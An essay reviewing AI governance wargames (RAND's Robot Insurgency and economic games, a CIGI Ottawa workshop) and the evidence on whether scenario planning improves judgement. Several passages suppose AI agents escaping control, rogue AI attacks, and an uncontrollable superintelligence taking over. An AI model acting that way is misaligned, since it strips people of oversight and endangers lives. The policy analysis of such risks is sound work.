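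In a different programme, RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, held one exercise in each of three countries: Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 serving senior officials played Cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The fictional government has backed FlowGPT, so ministers may have to restrict a product whose success they have promised. Players in Robot Insurgency did not face this conflict of interest.

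A game can end in a loss of governance control without any AI system escaping. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played from April 2025 to May 2026, using the Economic Crisis scenario and the Business and Civil Society scenario. The players came from three continents and included business and civil society leaders, think tank researchers, AI policy specialists and people who had worked in government.

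In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also expected the tax system to fail when people needed it most. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, half of it from taxes on wages. If total wages fall by 30 per cent, it loses $15 billion. If benefit payments also rise by $10 billion, it has $25 billion less for everything else, even if the economy is growing.

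Players, some of them business leaders, repeatedly worried that a few companies with transformative AI could become as powerful as governments. Such companies might resist oversight, capture the political process and gather enough wealth to destabilise democracy. The Silicon Blackmail storyline describes a similar threat, but here the players raised the concern. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate the most advanced systems themselves instead of relying on what companies report. It also recommends that they plan how to deal with dominant AI companies, from routine information-sharing to emergency intervention. A government would have to settle its legal power to intervene before a company can capture the political process, because that company could then block the necessary law.

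For the economic crisis, RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and approving emergency spending in advance, so that it starts once job losses pass a set threshold. If 200,000 people lost their jobs each month and a legislature took six months to pass a relief bill, 1.2 million people would be waiting by the time it passed. RAND also suggests trying out shorter working weeks, a universal basic income and national service before a crisis leaves no time to debate them. Players found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home, but the United States could lose economic and geopolitical ground if it slowed down.

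### How far the samples overlap

The two studies of 26 games probably share some games, so together they cover fewer than 52. Both include Business and Civil Society, and the loss-of-control study's period falls entirely within that of the economic study. The 17 European games also fall within both periods, and one of the five loss-of-control scenarios is European Energy.

RAND doesn't give the number of shared games, but its descriptions imply that the three reports cover between 30 and 69 different games. With no overlap, the total would be 26 + 26 + 17 = 69. But 22 of the loss-of-control games could have used the shared scenario, leaving one for each of the other four scenarios. The two larger studies would then cover only 30 different games, which could include all 17 European games. Players who ask for the same thing in two of the reports may therefore be the same people.

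The published reports also cover only part of the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds. One of the scenarios, Viral Uplift, is biological. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists disease surveillance, early warning and stronger intelligence work among the capabilities to develop.

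### Thirty people and five futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper in advance and spoke under the Chatham House Rule.

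Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three uncertainties: which of five paths AI progress follows to 2030, whether people can control AI, and whether there are many leading developers, two, or one. Of the 30 possible combinations, they chose five that raised neglected security problems, so most of the set is extreme. Three of the five involve artificial superintelligence (ASI). They skipped worlds in which AI stays at AGI because they expect ASI to follow almost immediately.

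| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | A point from the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026 but more reliable | Misuse | Wider adoption alone would transform national security |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks but short of AGI | Gradual disempowerment | People could permanently lose the skills to do some work without AI |
| Hypercompetition | Several superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners | A state might attack because it misjudged a rival's strength |
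| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Tyranny | A rival might strike with nuclear weapons before the gap grew too wide |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Prevention comes first, because emergency measures could ruin society too |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. They included the possibility because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control, and because it would be dangerous even if it worked.

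Participants discussed two versions of Hyperpower, one with an American owner and one with a Chinese owner. They argued about the benefits of the American version. Some thought superintelligence might solve every problem, while others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will rather than ideas. They identified no benefits in the Chinese version, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. The AI was equally capable in both, so the difference reflects what the participants thought of the two governments. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested only that Canada should hope to be on the right side of whoever had the technology. This may be the most useful result of the day, because it exposed a dependence for which nobody in the discussion had a better plan.

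Like RAND's players, the group on Rogue ASI considered electromagnetic pulse attacks. They concluded that destroying the world's electronics would cause mass starvation and the loss of much human knowledge. They suggested stockpiles, isolated networks and ways of running essential services without computers, but most of all they emphasized an international agreement to prevent anyone from building such a system.

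The main finding was that governments should prepare for the whole range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into "no regrets" actions, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They would start on both now because the stakes are so high. But some of the bets conflict. The bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one of the bets for Precarious Precipice is to agree international limits on how far society automates, if they prove necessary. A government can draft both policies but can't fully carry out both, so it eventually has to judge which future it is in.

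In the closing session, participants proposed creating a government office for advanced AI, treating some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure, and agreeing on measures of AI capability with a planned response at each threshold. Several said such a mix of people had not discussed the subject together before. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and name no Canadian policy that changed as a result of the workshop. Cass-Beggs used to head strategic foresight at the OECD, which may partly explain why the workshop's paths for AI progress closely resemble the OECD's.

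### What games can and cannot establish

Games are good at exposing gaps in a government's preparations. If experienced officials spend part of a two-hour meeting asking who can order a shutdown, and nobody knows, the gap is real whether or not the crisis happens. One clear example is enough, because anybody can check whether the plan or the legal authority exists. The requests for targeted shutdowns and for a channel to China are strong findings of this kind.

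Showing that a proposed remedy would work is harder. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for a way to counterattack rogue agents, but none of them had to use one. They also faced no consequences for their choices. A player who recommends cutting off a city's power doesn't have to live there, and no company lobbies against the decision.

Players also cannot learn from a game how likely the crisis is. AI agents escape in every run of Robot Insurgency because the designers wrote it that way, so further runs are not evidence that an escape is likely. Vivid details such as the 26 deaths in Los Angeles could even lead players to overestimate the likelihood.

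Smith and colleagues started with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from other national security agencies, others recommended by invitees or RAND's own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest. The players were therefore not a random sample, and people who take AGI seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 33 were analysts and only seven were current or former principals. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Four runs would be a small sample even if the groups had been random. If only 70 per cent of all groups would make a particular request, there would still be a 24 per cent chance that all four groups made it.

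The script has at least as much influence on the results as the choice of players. In Robot Insurgency, the designers withheld the culprit's identity, and players concluded that identifying the culprit was crucial. They may well be right, but they would have listed different priorities if the game had opened with a confession. The script also mattered in Ottawa, where one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence. The written scenarios already described whoever controls a superintelligence as having "effective omnipotence" over everyone else, so participants could hardly have concluded that concentrated control was safe.

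The published accounts also depend on whoever condenses the notes. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the economic games, and researchers then reviewed the result. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted their scenarios from the workshop's background paper, and the published versions compare 2030 with 2026, although the participants met in 2025. Readers therefore can't be sure exactly what the workshop participants were responding to.

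A better test would change one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with some groups able to trace the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. If groups that know the culprit still can't agree on a response, faster attribution is worth less than the first four groups believed. Quick agreement would give a government a reason to pay for faster attribution beyond the players' own requests. The comparison would be stronger if RAND assigned players to the versions at random, since former deputy secretaries might decide faster than junior analysts whatever information they had.

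## Evidence on whether scenarios improve judgement and decisions

RAND's plan to rerun a game with one thing changed is unusual. Researchers have seldom tested whether people who use scenarios judge or decide better than people who don't. Much of the case for scenarios rests instead on the poor record of forecasting.

### The record of AI forecasts

According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), most early attempts to forecast AI were not very effective. The paper names one clear exception, a 1995 forecast by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. Most AI forecasts can't use this method because they concern machine intelligence in general, which has no comparable rating scale.

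Katzke, of Convergence Analysis, collected more evidence of this kind in 2024. In a large survey, AI experts disagreed so widely on many questions that few of them could be close to the truth, and their answers also changed with the wording. Practised forecasters did little better, narrowly beating chance on questions about AI in a 2019 Metaculus tournament. A second analysis, of different AI questions, found better results, with a Brier score of 0.207 for their yes-or-no forecasts. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

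To combine subject expertise with forecasting skill, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction. After months of debate, the experts' estimates of the risk from AI were still much higher than the superforecasters'.

More recently, the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This problem differs from disagreement because a planner can correct for an error in a known direction, in this case by assuming faster progress. But benchmark scores can rise faster than the usefulness of AI, so the size of the correction is unclear. Even so, a ministry that plans only for the future the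 median expert forecasts is taking a risk.

This evidence shows that expert forecasting, the alternative to scenarios, is weak, but it doesn't show that scenarios work. The people who write and review AI scenarios are often the same experts whose forecasts have been poor.

### Ten likely steps

A good story can be convincing but improbable. In the classic demonstration, published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the year ahead. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, which cannot be right, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension.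 Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, uses a similar example in a discussion on the website Edge. A flood that kills 1,000 people somewhere in North America within thirty years must be at least as likely as such a flood caused by an earthquake breaking a dam, but the earthquake makes a better story. He says that when people are asked whether a forecast is accurate, they answer the easier question of whether it is interesting, without noticing the switch.

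Scenarios are prone to this because they have many steps. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Even if each step has a 95 per cent chance, the chance of all ten is only about 60 per cent.

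The 11 per cent is the chance of the whole story, not of its ending alone. If ten other storylines lead to the same ending, each with a 3 per cent chance, and at most one of the eleven can happen, then the ending has a 41 per cent chance. So a reader who dismisses the takeover in *AI 2027* because the plot is long is also mistaken. The plot's length is a reason to doubt the dates and details, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could take over in some other way.

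### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

Scenario consultants claim that imagining a wider range of futures makes people less overconfident. Tetlock tested this claim on political experts (recounted in Econlib, 2006). The experts gave probabilities for possible futures of Canada, which some people thought might break up, and of the Japanese economy. They then worked through detailed scenarios of how each outcome could come about and gave their probabilities again.

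Before the exercise, the probabilities added up to roughly 100 per cent, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterwards the average expert's total for Canada was 158 per cent. The experts rated each outcome as more likely after picturing it, but didn't lower their other estimates to compensate. They also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

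Dividing each probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 but wouldn't correct the judgement. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. Suppose an expert starts with 60 per cent for a united Canada and 40 for a break-up, and ends with 70 and 88. Scaled back to 100, these become 44 and 56, so without any new information the expert now thinks a break-up is more likely.

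More detail made the effect worse. It was also stronger in specialists than in people who knew the subject less well, and strongest in the specialists Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily doubt themselves. Foxes are normally better forecasters than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, but hedgehogs dismissed the strange scenarios, so their judgement suffered less. When Tetlock pointed out the faulty totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had made during the exercise.

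This is a concern for AI scenarios, which mostly describe change, often in great detail, and whose readers include many open-minded specialists. There are two reasons to treat the evidence with caution. First, LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and it concerns politics and economics in the last century. Second, an exercise that makes change seem more likely will score badly whenever things stay the same, as they did in Canada. If AI experts underestimate progress, the same bias could make their estimates more accurate, but only by luck, and it would raise their estimates just as much for scenarios that will never happen.

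Tetlock does see a use for scenarios in looking backwards. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. In the discussion on Edge, he says that imagining how events might have gone otherwise can remind them how little they knew beforehand. LeCompte notes, however, that when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100 per cent.

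Tetlock also later included scenarios in training for forecasters. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes how the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a series of forecasting tournaments, gave its volunteers less than an hour's training a year. Some learned probabilistic reasoning, and others learned to develop scenarios by exploring assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases. The scenario group was also told to make sure that their probabilities added up to 100, which addresses the mistake the experts on Canada had made. Collins considers the training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions, but because there were two kinds of training, its success can't be credited to scenarios alone.

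### Freight planners with four futures

Shardul Phadnis and his colleagues searched for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found three, all on students. Two measured confidence, with opposite results. Business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for figures such as profit margins. Psychology students who forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate became more confident than a control group. In the third experiment, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a choice was framed, and the students rated their own decisions more highly.

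Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency that wanted advice on real decisions about roads, railways and ports for the next thirty years. Several days beforehand, invited experts said which investments they would make and, at the first two sites, how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of organisation. Each group read its scenario, watched a video about it and judged the investments as if that future were coming. The groups then compared their conclusions. The experts answered the original questions again after working through their own scenario, and once more after hearing about all of them.

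At the port, 198 of the experts' 285 judgements had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence had barely risen, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. If they were overconfident, the scenarios didn't correct it. Experts who had been certain of a judgement were much less likely to revise it after one scenario (37 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent overall). Part of that difference may arise because someone who is already certain that a port should expand can't become more certain.

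Experts who worked with a single scenario tended to become more favourable towards investments that would be useful in it. When they changed their judgement of an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, the new judgement was more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgements. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experts whose opinions changed had also voted on which investments were useful. It still suggests that anyone who briefs officials with one scenario should show them a second before asking what they would do.

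The most encouraging result came from the federal agency, where 27 experts chose between four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure.

| Strategy | Chosen before the workshop | Chosen after all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible: carry out specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Second | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible: set aside money for the type of infrastructure | 7% | 11% |

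Scenario planners hope for more flexibility. But there was no control group that spent the day discussing freight without scenarios, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Participants could also see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible. The 351 recommendations came from only 27 people, which makes them much weaker evidence than recommendations from 351 different people. Nobody knows whether the flexible choices were better, since keeping options open costs money. Half of the recommendations were still for the least flexible strategy, perhaps because American roads and bridges needed repair in any future.

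A later experiment comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation had to change strategy to succeed, and those who had imagined several scenarios were better at abandoning a strategy that had stopped working. The size of the benefit depended on how well they had been doing before. Decisions in a simulation can be scored in a way that thirty years of freight planning can't, but the simulation has a known right answer, and nobody knows the right answer for AI policy.

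### What the reviews find

Reviews of the wider literature mostly find little evidence to review. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most authors explain how to run the process and assert that it works, but rarely produce robust evidence for the features they recommend. Oliver (2023) calls the evidence that organisations successfully turn scenario work into strategy "tenuous". *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024), which brings together earlier systematic reviews of exercises with public participation, leaves open how to evaluate the outcomes.

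The evidence that scenarios improve decisions is mostly anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how the delivery company UPS bought the chain Mail Boxes Etc. in 2001, which gave it more than 3,500 shops. One of four scenarios, a deregulated and globalised market called Brave New World, convinced the managers. The article also notes that there is almost no evidence about how scenario planning affects executives' judgement. UPS might have bought the shops anyway, and companies that made a bad purchase because of a scenario have less reason to talk about it. One study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but as Phadnis and colleagues point out, this may be because successful firms can afford planners.

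The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenarios in government and found several reasons why even well-made scenarios fail to affect policy. They may contain information that officials don't need, or lack the support of key people. Scenario writers may ignore how the institution works, or the institution may never make scenarios part of its routine. The agency says there is too little research to give much guidance on avoiding these problems.

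The evidence is thin and mixed. Scenarios change what people think, at least for a day, and may make them more willing to keep options open or to give up a failing plan. There is little evidence that scenarios make people better at judging what is likely, and some evidence that they make them worse. The AI exercises haven't provided better evidence, since none has published a comparison with officials who planned without scenarios. Crisis games have the further problem that their designers choose the crisis.

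### The dispute over probabilities

Tetlock's result is relevant to whether scenario writers should say how likely their scenarios are. Many refuse to, including the UK government, mainly because they worry that readers will treat the most likely scenario as a forecast and forget the others. A figure such as 15 per cent can also make a guess look rigorous, especially when it concerns something that has never happened.

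But anyone who has to allocate a budget needs to rank risks. Suppose one AI failure would cost £10 billion and another £1 billion. If the first has a 1 per cent chance and the second 20 per cent, the expected losses are £100 million and £200 million, so the smaller disaster deserves attention first. Officials without probabilities will probably prepare for whichever story frightened them more. Readers still form their own estimates when a scenario gives none, and Tetlock's experts show how inaccurate such estimates can be.

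Numbers also make it possible to tell whose predictions were wrong. On Edge, Tetlock describes pundits who put so many "mays" and "coulds" into a prediction that no one can score it afterwards. The AI Futures Project could grade actual progress at 65 per cent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted only because the scenario gave figures and dates.

One option is to keep the scenarios but assign probabilities to specific events rather than to whole scenarios. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes combining scenarios with such forecasts, partly so that governments can decide what to prepare for first.

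Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030. They agree on an early sign, such as AI completing month-long research projects by the end of 2027, and judge that it has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if automation is coming and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the chance of automation rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Forecasters can predict whether the sign will appear and be scored on the result, and officials can see from the scenario why it matters. This seems better than using forecasts or scenarios alone, although the 80 and 20 per cent figures are still guesses.

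### Choosing by the worst regret

A planner can also choose a policy without assigning probabilities to scenarios, by comparing regret. A policy's regret in a scenario is the difference between what it achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved there. The planner finds each policy's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the policy for which it is smallest.

In this invented example, a government can afford one of three policies. Each cell shows the benefit in billions of pounds, followed by the regret in brackets.

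| Policy | AI stalls | Steady progress | Open models spread | AI automates research | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidise adoption | 6 (0) | 9 (0) | 2 (5) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| Build backup systems | 3 (3) | 5 (4) | 7 (0) | 6 (3) | 4 |
| License developers | 1 (5) | 6 (3) | 3 (4) | 9 (0) | 5 |

If AI stalls, for example, the best policy is to subsidise adoption, which is worth 6. Backup systems are worth 3, so their regret is 3. They are the best policy in only one of the four scenarios, but they never fall more than 4 short of the best choice, so the rule selects them.

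Somebody at the meeting then proposes a fifth scenario, in which one company comes to dominate the market. Licensing would be worth 8 there, subsidies 3 and backup systems 2. The worst regret for backup systems rises to 6, while licensing stays at 5, so the government should now license developers, even though nothing has changed in the first four scenarios.

The trouble with the method is that nobody had to say how likely the fifth scenario was. If the first four are equally likely among themselves, licensing does better on average only when the fifth has a chance of more than about 8 per cent. The regret rule switches to licensing even if the chance is one in a million. Planners still make a judgement about likelihood when they decide which scenarios to write, because a scenario they leave out is treated as having zero probability and one they include counts as much as any other. The judgement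 is harder to see at that stage. Adding a policy can also change the choice, because it can raise the best result against which the others are measured.

The rule also needs a value for every cell, and estimating what licensing would be worth in a world of automated research may be no easier than estimating how likely that world is. The rule is probably most useful as a check. If the policy with the highest expected benefit also has an enormous worst regret, officials should re-examine the scenario that produces that regret before they commit.

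### Polyscene and choosing for diversity

Because so much depends on which scenarios get written, a rule for choosing them would help. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) proposes one and presents a program that applies it. Under this rule, the set should contain exactly one story for each different ending the analyst's model can reach.

The analyst describes the starting situation, the events that could happen, what each event requires and changes, and what the actors want. The analyst then chooses the drivers, the factors whose final values distinguish one future from another, and limits the number of events. The program searches all the sequences within that limit. It discards a story if it contradicts itself, if actors do things that don't serve their goals, if nothing the organisation cares about changes, or if it ends as the organisation expected. From the rest, it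 keeps one story for each combination of the drivers' final values.

The running example is a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The two drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether there is a war in the Middle East, so there are four possible endings. The program drops the one Shell expected, a united cartel and peace. When each story is limited to three events, the program finds two stories. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. A war with a divided cartel takes four events. Either the war or the split can come first, but the program keeps only one version because both have the same ending.

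To test the program, Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it the relations between six countries as of 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair may or may not be at war, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. With up to five events, the program produced eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 pairs went to war at some point. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each ends one of the scenarios. In a second test, on four shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

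Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including all three wars, so the first result is better than luck. A well-informed newspaper reader might have done as well, because they would also have started with the countries that were already hostile. The starting data come from 2021, but the researchers already knew what had happened since then when they wrote the rules and chose the countries. The shipping test is easier to pass because the three outcomes for each route (a closure, a diversion or both) cover almost every possibility except a few years without disruption.

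These tests also measure whether a set of scenarios included what happened, not whether anyone made better decisions because of it. Nobody has yet used the program for planning. It deliberately doesn't rank its scenarios by likelihood, so a government that applied the regret rule to them would give the strangest one full weight, and experts who read all eight might assign probabilities that total even more than 158 per cent.

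It would still be worth using a program to search for AI scenarios, because workshop participants have time for only a few stories and tend to choose familiar ones. The hard part would be writing the rules. Analysts broadly agree on what an embargo requires and what it does to an importer, but not on whether automated research leads to a sudden takeoff or whether a frightening accident makes governments cooperate. The rules would have to assume answers to such questions, and the program could search only the futures those answers allow.
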